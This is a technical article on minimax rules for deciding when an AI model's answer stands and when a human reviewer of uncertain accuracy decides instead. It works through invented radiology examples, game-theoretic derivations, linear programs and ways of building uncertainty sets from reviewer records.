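# Minimax deferral to human reviewers whose accuracy is uncertain

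## Deferral to a human reviewer and why the reviewer's accuracy is uncertain

In deferral, a rule decides for each case whether an AI model's answer stands or a human reviewer answers instead. Online platforms use deferral when their software removes plainly prohibited posts and passes ambiguous ones to moderators, and researchers study it for medical images and bail decisions. A good rule depends on how often the reviewer is right on each kind of case. Minimax deferral is meant for situations where nobody knows this precisely. It selects the rule that performs best against the least favourable reviewer that the evidence leaves plausible.

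Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, consider a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays in which either the model or a radiologist decides each case, but not both. They prefer this to showing the radiologist the model's prediction, because people tend to rely on such advice even when it is wrong.

### The best rule for a known reviewer

Suppose a hospital sorts its films into three types before anyone reads them, using only information the software already has. The figures are invented.

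| Type of film | Share of all films | Model is right | Radiologist is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 60% | 95% | 90% |
| Taken in bed | 30% | 80% | 88% |
| After chest surgery | 10% | 70% | 85% |

The last column gives the radiologist's *error profile*, the probability of a right answer on each type of case. The *deferral rule* assigns each type to the model or to the reviewer (called the "expert" in most papers). *Team accuracy* is the share of all cases that end with a right answer. A missed pneumonia and a false alarm lower it equally, which a hospital may not want, but this keeps the algebra short.

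Write $p_k$ for the share of type $k$, $m_k$ for the model's accuracy on it and $h_k$ for the reviewer's. Let $d_k$ be 1 if the rule defers type $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then team accuracy is

$$A(d,h)=\sum_k p_k\big[(1-d_k)\,m_k+d_k\,h_k\big]=\sum_k p_k m_k+\sum_k p_k\,d_k\,(h_k-m_k).$$

The model alone would score the sum of the $p_k m_k$, whatever the rule. Deferring type $k$ adds $p_k(h_k-m_k)$ to that score, which is positive when the reviewer is more accurate on that type and negative when the model is. The types don't interact, so the best rule treats each one separately. It defers when $h_k>m_k$, keeps the case with the model when $h_k<m_k$, and can do either in a tie. In the example, the hospital should defer the bedside and post-surgical films. The model alone scores 88.0%, the radiologist alone 88.9%, and the team 91.9%.

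Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the same result when each input is its own type. The best classifier picks the most probable label, and the best rule defers when the reviewer's chance of being right on that input is at least the probability of that label. If the reviewer's time on each deferral is counted as a loss of $c$ points of accuracy, the reviewer has to be better by more than $c$ points. If the radiologist has time for only a fifth of the films, the hospital should start with the type where the gap is widest (post-surgical, 15 points) and spend the remaining time on bedside films.

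By the same formula, a rule that sends type $k$ to the wrong party lowers team accuracy by $p_k\,|h_k-m_k|$. For each misdirected case, the chance of a correct decision falls by the gap between the two parties' chances of being right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive this for chains of models in which a model that uses less compute can call on one that uses more, and they point out that deferral to an expert has the same structure.

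An error about the reviewer's accuracy therefore does harm only when it changes which rule is best. Suppose the hospital believes the radiologist is right on 88% of bedside films, but the true figure is 81%. The team does worse than the hospital expected, but the rule is still the best one available because the model is right on only 80% of those films. If the true figure is 76%, team accuracy drops from the expected 91.9% to 88.3%. Had the hospital known this, it would have kept the bedside films with the model and scored 89.5%. The rule therefore accounts for 1.2 points of the drop (30% of films times a gap of 4 points), and this avoidable loss is the *regret*. No rule could have recovered the other 2.4 points.

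If the reviewer is equally accurate on everything, only $m_k$ varies, and a designer can ignore the reviewer's profile and defer whenever the model's confidence is low. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example where this rule fails. A model that screens for melanoma is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind, so it passes those cases to a doctor, who is even worse at detecting it. The model should have classified those cases itself, despite its low confidence.

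### Fitting the rule to recorded answers

Madras and colleagues introduced the term "learning to defer" for methods that fit the rule to data, and much later work builds on the version by Mozannar and Sontag. The training data consist of inputs, their true labels and a reviewer's answers. Mozannar and Sontag's classifier has one output for each label and an extra output for "defer". Training raises the output for the true label on every example, and raises "defer" only on examples where the reviewer's answer was right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score for "defer" becomes proportional to the reviewer's chance of being right on that input, and the score for each label becomes proportional to the probability of that label. Picking the highest score then reproduces the optimal rule. The learned rule is usually called a *rejector*, and its only information about the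 reviewer comes from the recorded answers. Madras and colleagues treat the reviewer as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and colleagues treat the reviewer as a fixed predictor. A rejector trained on Dr A's answers from 2023 is therefore fitted to how she performed that year.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The most obvious problem is a shortage of data. Each usable record needs both the reviewer's answer and a trustworthy label, and in medicine the label often comes from people too. Mozannar and colleagues describe a chest X-ray label that rests on the consensus of three or more radiologists, while the recorded answer comes from another, so a single training example takes at least four readings. The designer then has to divide these examples among case types. If a radiologist gets 88% right on 40 bedside films, the usual 95% margin is about 10 points either way. That range includes the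 model's 80%, so 40 films are too few to determine which of them should read the next one. Distinguishing a reviewer from a model that is only 2 points worse would take about a thousand films of that type, even if the model's accuracy were known exactly.

More data doesn't solve the next problem, which is that reviewers often have information the model lacks, such as an earlier film or a conversation with the patient. This information is a large part of why deferral can help at all, but the rule has to decide without it. Suppose an earlier film exists for 65% of bedside patients, and the radiologist is right 95% of the time with it and 75% without it. The radiologist's average accuracy is then 88%, as in the table. Ideally, the rule would defer only the patients who have an earlier film, but it can't identify them without access to the archive. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*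 (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the rejector must be accurate enough to locate where each member of the team is better, which becomes unattainable when the human relies on information the system cannot observe.

I would separate two consequences here.

Without access to the archive, no deferral rule, cautious or not, can achieve all the accuracy that would be possible with it. The radiologist's average accuracy can also change. If the hospital starts taking transfers and only 20% of bedside patients have an earlier film, the same radiologist is right on 79% of bedside patients, and the model is then more accurate than the radiologist.

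Reviewers also differ from one another in accuracy. *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing* reports the sensitivity and specificity of three radiologists who looked for tuberculosis on chest CT scans. Sensitivity is the share of patients with tuberculosis whom the radiologist flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the radiologist clears.

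| Radiologist's experience | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Best to defer when the model's probability of disease is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 72.7% (59.3–83.2) | 82.5% (77.9–86.3) | 19% to 75% |
| 15 years | 69.1% (55.5–80.2) | 73.9% (68.8–78.4) | 27% to 70% |
| 22 years | 83.6% (71.5–91.5) | 62.8% (57.4–67.9) | 31% to 79% |

The last column follows from the optimal rule and is not in the study. A deferral system can group scans by the model's estimated probability of disease, $q$, but it can't use "has tuberculosis" as a case type because the diagnosis is not yet known. A reader with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ is right on such a group with probability $qs+(1-q)c$, and the model is right with probability $q$ or $1-q$, whichever is larger. The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that a reader's sensitivity and specificity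 stay the same at every $q$. The second assumption is surely too generous, because scans that are hard for software are often hard for people.

Even so, the effect is large enough that whether to defer can depend on which radiologist is on duty. On a scan with a 25% probability of disease, the model would predict no disease and be right 75% of the time. Deferring to the radiologist with 8 years' experience raises the chance of a right answer to 80%, while deferring to the one with 22 years' experience lowers it to 68%.

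The sensitivities rest on only 55 tuberculosis patients, and their intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking. The specificities are firmer, since the intervals for the least and the most experienced reader are about 10 points apart. Three readers is a small sample, but a chest X-ray study also found large differences between readers. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* tested six groups of readers, who looked for collapsed lungs on 125 films without AI assistance. Their scores on AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.607 to 0.908, compared with 0.965 for the software alone. An AUC combines results from all the films, so it is not an error profile, but such a wide range is hard to reconcile with a single profile for everyone.

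Such differences have more than one cause. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, argue that doctors disagree because they differ in skill as well as in preferences, such as how much they dread missing a case, and that the standard analysis considers only preferences. The tuberculosis figures are consistent with both explanations. The most experienced radiologist catches more disease and raises more false alarms than the least experienced, which could reflect only a greater readiness to say "yes". But the radiologist with 15 years' experience does worse on both measures than the one with 8, which a different threshold can't by itself explain. For deferral, a reviewer's profile matters more than its cause, but the cause affects how well a designer can predict the profile. A CV may not help much with that prediction. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024),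 in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found among 140 radiologists that years of experience and subspecialty did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected a reader. This evidence is indirect, because the study's finding concerns the effect of AI assistance rather than unaided accuracy.

Madras and colleagues are less concerned about this. They suggest that the training answers could come from many decision-makers, since people's decisions show common trends, and that a model trained on some decision-makers could then work with others. Pooling relieves the shortage of data, but it fits the rule to an average reviewer, and no actual reviewer may match that average. With the three radiologists above given equal weight, the pooled rule would defer at probabilities between 26% and 75%. At 25% it would leave the scan with the model and lose the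 5 points that the least experienced reader would have added.

Staff turnover makes this problem routine, because the records describe whoever used to do the job. The accuracy of a reviewer who stays also changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study with 197 radiologists in which specificity fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A fall of that size in accuracy on bedside films would exceed the radiologist's 8-point lead in the invented hospital. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) notes that workload and fatigue also affect which reviewers are available.

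### Three ways to respond

A designer who doubts the profile can use it anyway. This means taking the single best estimate, the *nominal profile*, and adopting the rule that would be optimal if it were true, the *tailored rule*. Or the designer can put probabilities on the possible profiles and choose the rule that does best on average. The third course is to guard against the worst plausible reviewer: collect every profile that the evidence doesn't rule out into an *uncertainty set* $U$, and choose the rule whose lowest team accuracy over that set is highest,

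$$\max_d\;\min_{h\in U}\;A(d,h).$$

This is the *worst-case rule*, also called maximin, or minimax when counting errors instead of right answers. Suppose the hospital knows only that its radiologist gets between 76% and 94% of bedside films right, but is sure of the other figures. The tailored rule defers those films and could score as little as 88.3%. Keeping them with the model guarantees 89.5%, which is 2.4 points less than the tailored rule would score if the original estimate of 88% was right.

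## How the worst-case deferral rule is derived

In the invented hospital, only the figure for bedside films was in doubt, so the worst plausible reviewer was easy to find. A designer usually doubts every entry of the error profile. The objective is still to maximize the lowest team accuracy $A(d,h)$ over $U$, but $d_k$, the probability that the rule defers a case of type $k$, can now be any number from 0 to 1. The designer first fixes a rule, then finds the minimum over every reviewer in $U$ for that rule.

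The minimax criterion is much older than deferral. The University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald* traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald, a statistician, defined minimax decision rules. Another St Andrews biography notes some disagreement about how much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) assumes that the statistician knows only that a probability distribution belongs to a given class. In one of his examples, an inspector tests a sample from a factory lot and must then accept or reject the lot without knowing what share of its units are defective. In deferral, the uncertainty set corresponds to Wald's class.

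Wald's theory also covers how many observations to make and what to decide after each possible sample. The deferral objective uses his minimax criterion, but only after the data have fixed $U$. Whether $U$ contains the true reviewer is a separate statistical question.

### A separate interval for each case type

The simplest uncertainty set is a *box set*, in which the reviewer's accuracy on type $k$ can be anywhere between $\ell_k$ and $u_k$, whatever their accuracy on the other types. Researchers in robust optimization, which studies decisions that must hold up for every plausible value of an unknown quantity, call such sets "rectangular". In 2005, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui used this property for sequences of decisions, where it lets a planner work out the worst case one state at a time.

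It does the same for case types. Raising $h_k$ either raises team accuracy or leaves it unchanged, because $p_k$ and $d_k$ are never negative. Whatever the rule, then, accuracy is lowest when the reviewer is at the bottom of every interval:

$$\min_{h\in U}A(d,h)=\sum_k p_k\big[(1-d_k)\,m_k+d_k\,\ell_k\big].$$

This is the formula for a known reviewer with $\ell_k$ in place of $h_k$, so the earlier solution still applies. The worst-case rule defers type $k$ when $\ell_k>m_k$ and keeps it with the model when $\ell_k<m_k$. Team accuracy is then at least the sum of $p_k\max(m_k,\ell_k)$, as long as the true profile is in the box.

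The rule doesn't depend on the upper ends $u_k$, so it treats a reviewer whose accuracy is somewhere between 78% and 98% the same as one whose accuracy is between 78% and 80%. Choosing between the two parties at random doesn't improve the guarantee, because the guaranteed accuracy is linear in each $d_k$ and is therefore highest at an endpoint. If $\ell_k=m_k$, both choices give the same guarantee, but the designer should defer, since the reviewer may well turn out better than $\ell_k$ and can't turn out worse.

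The argument requires only that $U$ contains the profile at the bottom of every interval, so the intervals don't have to be independent. It also covers a reviewer whose accuracy falls on all types together when they are tired.

Because that profile is the worst one for every rule, the result still holds when the rule is restricted. A hospital whose radiologist has time for only a fifth of the films should rank the types by $\ell_k-m_k$ instead of by $h_k-m_k$. The same substitution works in training. A designer could take Mozannar and Sontag's training formula, which Mou and colleagues write out, and apply the "defer" term to every example with a weight of $\ell(x)$, the lower end of the reviewer's interval for input $x$, instead of only to the examples that the reviewer got right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the system would then defer when $\ell(x)$ is at least the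 probability of the most likely label. However, a trustworthy $\ell(x)$ for each individual X-ray is much harder to obtain than a lower end for three broad types.

The model's accuracy $m_k$ may also be uncertain, lying somewhere between $a_k$ and $b_k$. Team accuracy is lowest when both accuracies are at the bottom of their intervals, so the worst-case rule defers when $\ell_k>a_k$. This comparison favours whichever party has the longer test record. A hospital might test its model on 4,000 archived films but have only 40 of its radiologist's answers on films of the same type. The margin of error is then about 1 point either way for the model and about 10 for the radiologist, so the radiologist's measured accuracy must be nearly 9 points higher than the model's before the rule defers. This handicap comes from the shortage of records, not from any lack of skill. It would shrink if the hospital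 also doubted the model's measured accuracy, for instance because the archived films came from older equipment.

### An example with three case types

In an example with three equally common case types, the reviewer's true accuracy on each type may be up to 10 percentage points above or below the estimate.

| Case type | Model is right | Reviewer, estimate | Reviewer, interval | Tailored rule | Worst-case rule |
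|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 95% | 90% | 80–100% | Model | Model |
| Type 2 | 80% | 88% | 78–98% | Reviewer | Model |
| Type 3 | 60% | 75% | 65–85% | Reviewer | Reviewer |

On type 3, the reviewer is more accurate than the model even at the bottom of the interval. On type 2, the bottom of the reviewer's interval is 78%, 2 points below the model's accuracy, so the worst-case rule leaves those cases with the model even though the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 8 points higher than the model's.

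| Rule | Team accuracy if the estimates are right | Lowest team accuracy over the box |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything with the model | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Defer type 3 (worst-case rule) | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Defer types 2 and 3 (tailored rule) | 86.0% | 79.3% |
| Defer everything | 84.3% | 74.3% |

The worst-case rule raises guaranteed accuracy by 0.7 points but lowers accuracy by 2.7 points if the estimates are right. Both figures come from type 2, which makes up a third of the cases. The gain is a third of the reviewer's possible 2-point deficit, and the loss is a third of the estimated 8-point lead. This is a poor trade for a designer who thinks every value between 78% and 98% is about equally likely, since the reviewer would be the less accurate of the two in only a tenth of that range. The rule makes more sense for someone who suspects that the estimate is out of date, or who has promised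 that the team will never drop below 80%.

Even in the worst case here, the tailored rule scores one point more than the model alone, because the 5 points that the reviewer is sure to add on type 3 outweigh the 2 points that deferral may lose on type 2.

### When a reviewer can't be weak everywhere at once

A box set that covers every type allows the reviewer's accuracy to be at the bottom of every interval at once, but sometimes the designer knows that this can't happen. Suppose that half of a hospital's films show adults and half show children, and that the model is right on 80% of each. The hospital has two radiologists, and whoever is on duty reads the films that the rule defers. The adult specialist is right on 92% of adult films and 68% of children's films. The children's specialist is right on 78% of adult films and 96% of children's films. The hospital doesn't know how the two divide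 the shifts.

The box around these figures has lower ends of 78% and 68%, both below 80%, so the lower-bound rule would defer nothing. But no division of shifts produces a reviewer that weak on both. The real uncertainty set contains the two specialists' profiles and every weighted average of them, one for each way of dividing the shifts. This set is *convex*, meaning that it contains all the weighted averages of its members.

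| Rule | Adult specialist always on duty | Children's specialist always on duty | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Defer adult films only | 86% | 79% | 79% |
| Defer children's films only | 74% | 88% | 74% |
| Defer everything | 80% | 87% | 80% |
| Defer all adult films and half the children's films | 83% | 83% | 83% |

Under a shared rota, a rule's team accuracy lies between its figures for the two specialists, so the last column gives the accuracy that the rule guarantees. No rule that treats all films of one type alike can guarantee more than 80%. Deferring all the adult films and half the children's films guarantees 83%, because it hedges against either specialist being on duty. Deferring the adult films raises accuracy on those films by 12 points if the adult specialist is on duty and lowers it by 2 points if the children's specialist is. Deferring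 half the children's films lowers accuracy on children's films by an average of 6 points with the adult specialist and raises it by an average of 8 with the children's specialist. The net gain is 6 points on half of the caseload whoever is on duty, or 3 points overall.

The hospital could toss a coin for each child's film or defer every other one, but the choice must be unrelated to the film's difficulty. If a technician picked the harder half for the radiologist, the accuracies in the profile would no longer apply to the deferred films.

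### The least favourable profile

The hedge is an instance of a general result about games. Imagine an opponent who chooses the reviewer's profile from $U$ and wants team accuracy to be as low as possible. Whatever the designer gains the opponent loses, which makes the game *zero-sum*. For a fixed profile, team accuracy is a straight line in each deferral probability, and for a fixed rule it is a straight line in each $h_k$. If $U$ is convex, closed and bounded, and the rule may randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and it makes no difference who chooses first:

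$$\max_d\;\min_{h\in U}A(d,h)\;=\;\min_{h\in U}\;\max_d A(d,h)\;=\;\min_{h\in U}\;\sum_k p_k\max(m_k,h_k).$$

In the last expression, an opponent chooses a profile first, knowing that the designer will respond with the best rule for it. A profile that achieves this minimum is a *least favourable profile*. It describes the plausible reviewer who can add the least to the model, who may not be the one with the lowest overall accuracy. A reviewer who is very poor on some type of case does no extra harm, because the designer would keep those cases with the model.

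For the two specialists, the least favourable profile arises when the adult specialist works four sevenths of the shifts. The average reviewer is then right on 86% of adult films and 80% of children's films, and the best rule for that reviewer scores 83%, which matches the guarantee in the table. The reviewer and the model tie on children's films, the type on which the worst-case rule randomizes. A worst-case rule is always one of the best rules for a least favourable profile, so it never randomizes on a type where that profile and the model differ in accuracy.

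A rule can be best for the least favourable profile without being a worst-case rule. Deferring only the adult films also scores 83% against that profile, but falls to 79% if the children's specialist works every shift. A designer who found the least favourable profile and chose arbitrarily among the best rules for it could lose the guarantee.

Wald's 1950 book uses the same connection with games, treating the statistician's problem as a two-player zero-sum game. A paper with the same title, Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), shows that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. The 1939 paper already contained the idea of a least favourable *prior*, a probability distribution over the possibilities that makes the best achievable average result as poor as possible. In deferral, this prior reduces to a single profile if $U$ is convex, because team accuracy depends on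 a distribution over reviewers only through their average profile, and that average is itself a member of $U$. A worst-case designer therefore chooses as if averaging over the least favourable prior that the evidence allows.

### Computing the rule

A *linear program* maximizes a sum of weighted unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software solves very large ones. If $U$ consists of all the weighted averages of a finite list of profiles $h^1,\dots,h^J$, the lowest accuracy of any rule occurs at one of the listed profiles. Let $v$ be the guarantee. The worst-case rule then solves

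$$\max_{d,\,v}\;v\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le A(d,h^j)\ \text{for every }j,\qquad 0\le d_k\le 1.$$

With the two specialists there are two constraints on $v$, and the solution makes both of them hold with equality at 83%.

A list of corners isn't always practical. A box over 20 case types has more than a million of them, and evidence often comes as inequalities anyway, such as a lower limit on the reviewer's average accuracy. Suppose the inequalities are $\sum_k G_{ik}h_k\ge g_i$, one for each $i$. Linear-programming duality, which turns a minimum under linear constraints into a maximum over one weight $y_i$ per constraint, then gives an equivalent problem:

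$$\max_{d,\,y}\;\sum_k p_k(1-d_k)m_k+\sum_i g_i\,y_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i G_{ik}\,y_i=p_k d_k,\quad y_i\ge 0,\quad 0\le d_k\le 1.$$

The designer can add a limit on the reviewer's time, $\sum_k p_k d_k\le\beta$, and the problem is still a linear program.

Randomization also makes the computation easier. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, study deferral to a single known reviewer under constraints such as a cap on the reviewer's workload. They prove that finding the best rule without randomization is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. As in packing a knapsack, each type takes up some of the reviewer's time and adds some accuracy, and the best combination may leave some time unused. Once the rule may defer a fraction of a type, the problem becomes a linear program. Under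 a workload cap alone, the designer can start with the types where deferral adds the most accuracy per case and defer only part of the last type if the whole of it would exceed the cap.

A worst case over reviewers creates the same difficulty even if the reviewer's time is unlimited. Suppose deferring type $k$ gains $w_k$ with one reviewer and loses $w_k$ with another. Suppose also that deferring one further type gains the total of all the $w_k$ with the second reviewer and nothing with the first. A rule without randomization can then guarantee half of that total only if the $w_k$ divide into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is a classic NP-hard problem. With 20 types, a computer can try all million or so rules, but the difficulty becomes serious when almost every input is its own type.

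Some organizations can't randomize, or won't, because they don't want to tell a patient that a coin toss decided who read the film. *The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) studies high-stakes decisions of this kind, and its main result shows what else might close the gap. The decision-maker has an uncertainty set and also believes that even the best policy for the true situation wouldn't achieve much. For example, a parent company might trust that its store manager's past product choices were close to the best available. The decision-maker can then discard every possibility under which some policy would have done much better. Sturt proves that, if computing a policy's worst case is a convex problem, the largest improvement such a belief can make to the guarantee equals the gap between the two orders of play.

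For the two specialists, that gap is 3 points, from 80% without randomization to 83% with it. Suppose the hospital were confident that no rule, even one chosen with full knowledge of the rota, could score above 83%. Only the least favourable division of shifts is consistent with this belief, and under that division the hospital can guarantee 83% without randomizing by deferring every case. A belief that precise would be hard to justify, so Sturt recommends examining a policy's guarantees under a range of such beliefs.

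### What earlier deferral work guards against

The derivation above uses a few lines of algebra for the lower-bound rule and textbook results on games and linear programs for the rest. No published paper appears to state exactly this objective and test it on human reviewers. Several papers on deferral optimize a worst case, but over something other than the reviewer's error profile.

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, take the worst case over protected groups. One version of their method trains a classifier and a deferral system together to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss. In the notation used here, the reviewers' accuracies stay fixed and the case mix $p_k$ varies by group. They prove that, with two groups, the gap between the groups' losses is no larger under this version than under ordinary training.

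They also tested it on about 25,000 Twitter posts with 20 simulated reviewers, most of them less accurate on posts in African-American English. The worst-group version got 98% of posts right, compared with 92% for ordinary joint training and 89% for the classifier alone. A rule that exactly maximized average accuracy would do at least as well on that measure as a worst-group rule, so the 6-point gain must come partly from the training procedure, which minimizes a smooth substitute for the error rate. A similar gain should not be expected from guarding against uncertainty about reviewers' accuracy.

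*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) takes the worst case over small changes to the input. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) takes the worst case over hidden factors that may have influenced the past human decisions a system learns from.

The closest related work outside deferral is *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, in which Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) train a program to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. They choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst probability distribution over a finite population of partners, and they prove with the minimax theorem that the order in which the policy and distribution are chosen doesn't matter. Their worst distribution corresponds to the four-sevenths rota. In experiments that included a simulated cooking task, their policies were more robust than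 policies trained against copies of themselves or against an even mix of partners. The training partners were other programs, which differed in how much weight they gave to others' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. These partners acted alongside the trained program throughout, whereas a reviewer in deferral takes over the whole decision.

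## Building the set of plausible reviewers from data

How a designer should build the uncertainty set depends on what the records contain, and most of all on whether they include the person who will review the next case.

### Intervals for one known reviewer

If the reviewer is known and is staying, the designer can count her right answers on each type of case. Suppose she got a share $\hat h_k$ of $n_k$ cases right. Only the lower end of the interval affects the worst-case rule, so a one-sided bound is enough. The usual normal approximation to a 95% bound is

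$$\ell_k=\hat h_k-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat h_k(1-\hat h_k)}{n_k}}.$$

If the reviewer is in truth no better than the model on some type, the chance that her record leads the rule to defer it is then about 5% at most. Setting $\ell_k=m_k$ and solving for $n_k$ gives the number of records at which deferral becomes justified:

$$n_k=\frac{1.645^2\;\hat h_k(1-\hat h_k)}{(\hat h_k-m_k)^2}.$$

In the example with three equally common case types, the reviewer's estimated accuracy was 88% on type 2 and 75% on type 3, compared with 80% and 60% for the model.

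| Records needed | Type 2 (lead of 8 points) | Type 3 (lead of 15 points) |
|---|---|---|
| One 95% bound | 45 | 23 |
| All three bounds hold together with 95% confidence | 75 | 38 |
| The same, with an 80% chance that the bound clears the model | 146 | 74 |

Type 1 has no column because the model is more accurate there, and more records would only confirm it.

The designer decides which types to defer after looking at all three bounds, so the team's guarantee requires all of them to hold at once. To account for this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk equally among the bounds, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.128. With 20 types the multiplier would be 2.81, and a type like type 2 would need 130 records. The number of records needed per type grows slowly with the number of types, but 20 such types would need 2,600 in all.

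The figures of 45 and 75 also depend on the measured accuracy being exactly 88%. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 88% will score below that about half the time, so a designer who collects 75 records has only about an even chance of being able to defer type 2. Collecting 146 records raises that chance to 80%.

Even these numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the normal approximation is poor for small samples and high accuracies. For a reviewer with 40 right answers out of 45, the approximation gives a lower bound of 81%, but an exact binomial calculation gives 78%, which is below the model's accuracy. A record of 67 out of 76 would be enough for the exact bound to reach that level.

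### A pool of observed reviewers

Dr A's record, however long, doesn't show how accurate her replacement will be. The designer needs records from several reviewers, and can then choose the rule with the best worst-case performance across them. A well-developed version of this idea in machine learning, *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), trains a model to do as well as possible on whichever group of data it handles worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) defines the uncertainty set as every mixture of the groups. As with the two specialists, the worst mixture is always a single group, so guarding against each reviewer in the pool also covers every way of dividing the shifts among them.

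To train a rejector like this, the designer could let each reviewer's cases form a group. In the notation of *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), adapted to deferral, training would look for

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal X_j|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal X_j} f_\theta(i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the rejector's parameters, $\mathcal X_j$ for the recorded cases of reviewer $j$, and $f_\theta(i)$ for the team's loss on case $i$. The standard algorithm gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses as training proceeds, and updates the network on the weighted average.

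This objective can't distinguish a weak reviewer from one who gets difficult cases. If the senior radiologist receives the worst films, her group will have a high loss however good she is, and training will concentrate on it. Having every reviewer read the same films removes the problem. It also requires fewer labels, since each film needs a trustworthy diagnosis only once. Reviewers' identities may also be missing from part of an archive. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) extends group DRO to data in which only some examples have a recorded group.

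Small records can make the worst case look either worse or better than it is. Suppose 20 reviewers are all right on exactly 88% of type 2 cases, and each has a record of 40. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 78%, so the worst-case rule would keep those cases with the model although every reviewer is 8 points more accurate than the model. A flexible rejector can make the worst case look too good, because it can fit the quirks of each reviewer's record. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports that large networks can have a low worst-group loss in training and a much higher one on new data unless the designer applies strong regularization, which limits how closely the network fits its training examples.

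A single bad record can also determine the whole rule. As *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, outliers tend to dominate the worst case, and one earlier method responds by discarding a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. Discarding reviewers is riskier than discarding data points, because a discarded reviewer may have been unlucky or may be the kind of reviewer the rule was meant to guard against.

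Training can be simpler than the min-max formula suggests. Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, prove that a minimax theorem holds for group DRO if the model can represent any bounded function. For two common losses, cross-entropy and squared error, a convex optimization then finds the least favourable mixture of groups, and the designer fits an ordinary model to that mixture. In their experiments this matched or beat the standard group DRO methods. The least favourable mixture has the same role as the rota on which the adult specialist works four sevenths of the shifts. However, both losses measure the quality of predicted probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to team accuracy, where the best rule for the least favourable reviewer may not be the rule with the best worst-case accuracy.

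A new reviewer may be less accurate than everyone in the observed pool. Suppose 19 observed reviewers and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. If no two are equally accurate on type 2, each of the 20 has the same chance of being the worst on it, so the next reviewer is worse on it than all 19 with probability 1/20. With only three observed reviewers, as in the tuberculosis study, the probability is 1/4.

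The 1/20 bound applies to one case type. With three types, the chance that the next reviewer falls below the whole pool on at least one of them could be as high as 3/20. A designer can avoid this increase by using team accuracy, a single number for each reviewer. She chooses the rule using some reviewers, then computes the team accuracy it would achieve with each of 19 others, who must not have influenced the choice. The probability that the next reviewer brings team accuracy below the lowest of those 19 figures is at most 1/20, however many case types there are. This bound applies to accuracy measured on the same test, so it is less informative about true accuracy when the test is short.

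This check is expensive because it requires 2,850 readings, in addition to the labels, if each of the 19 reviewers reads 50 films of each of three types. It also depends on hiring staying the same. If an agency starts to supply reviewers from a different training programme, they are no longer exchangeable with the earlier reviewers, and the 1/20 figure no longer holds.

### Balls around an estimated distribution

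Another way to build the set is to include every distribution within a chosen distance of an estimated one. Such a set is called a "ball". One such distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

This construction doesn't help the designer choose a rule when it is applied to the joint distribution of case types, the model's answers, the reviewer's answers and the true labels. Team accuracy is the probability that the final answer is right. Within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, an opponent can move probability $\varepsilon$ from cases that end in a right answer to cases that end in a wrong one. For moderate values of $\varepsilon$, this lowers every rule's accuracy by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the tailored rule is also the worst-case rule, and the guarantee is lower but the decisions are the same. The *Kullback–Leibler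 divergence*, a measure based on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, also leaves the choice unchanged among rules that don't randomize, because their lowest accuracy depends only on their nominal accuracy and rises with it.

For the ball to affect the rule, the designer has to hold the case mix and the model's accuracy fixed and let only the reviewer vary. The total variation condition then becomes

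$$\sum_k p_k\,|h_k-\hat h_k|\le\varepsilon,$$

which limits the reviewer's average deviation from the estimate. To do the most harm, an opponent concentrates the whole shortfall on a type that the rule defers. If $\varepsilon$ isn't so large that the reviewer's accuracy there would reach zero, the result is

$$\min_h A(d,h)=A(d,\hat h)-\varepsilon\,\max_k d_k.$$

A rule therefore loses $\varepsilon$ once, whether it defers one type or ten. The worst-case rule defers everything the tailored rule defers if the total estimated gain from deferral exceeds $\varepsilon$, and nothing if the gain is smaller.

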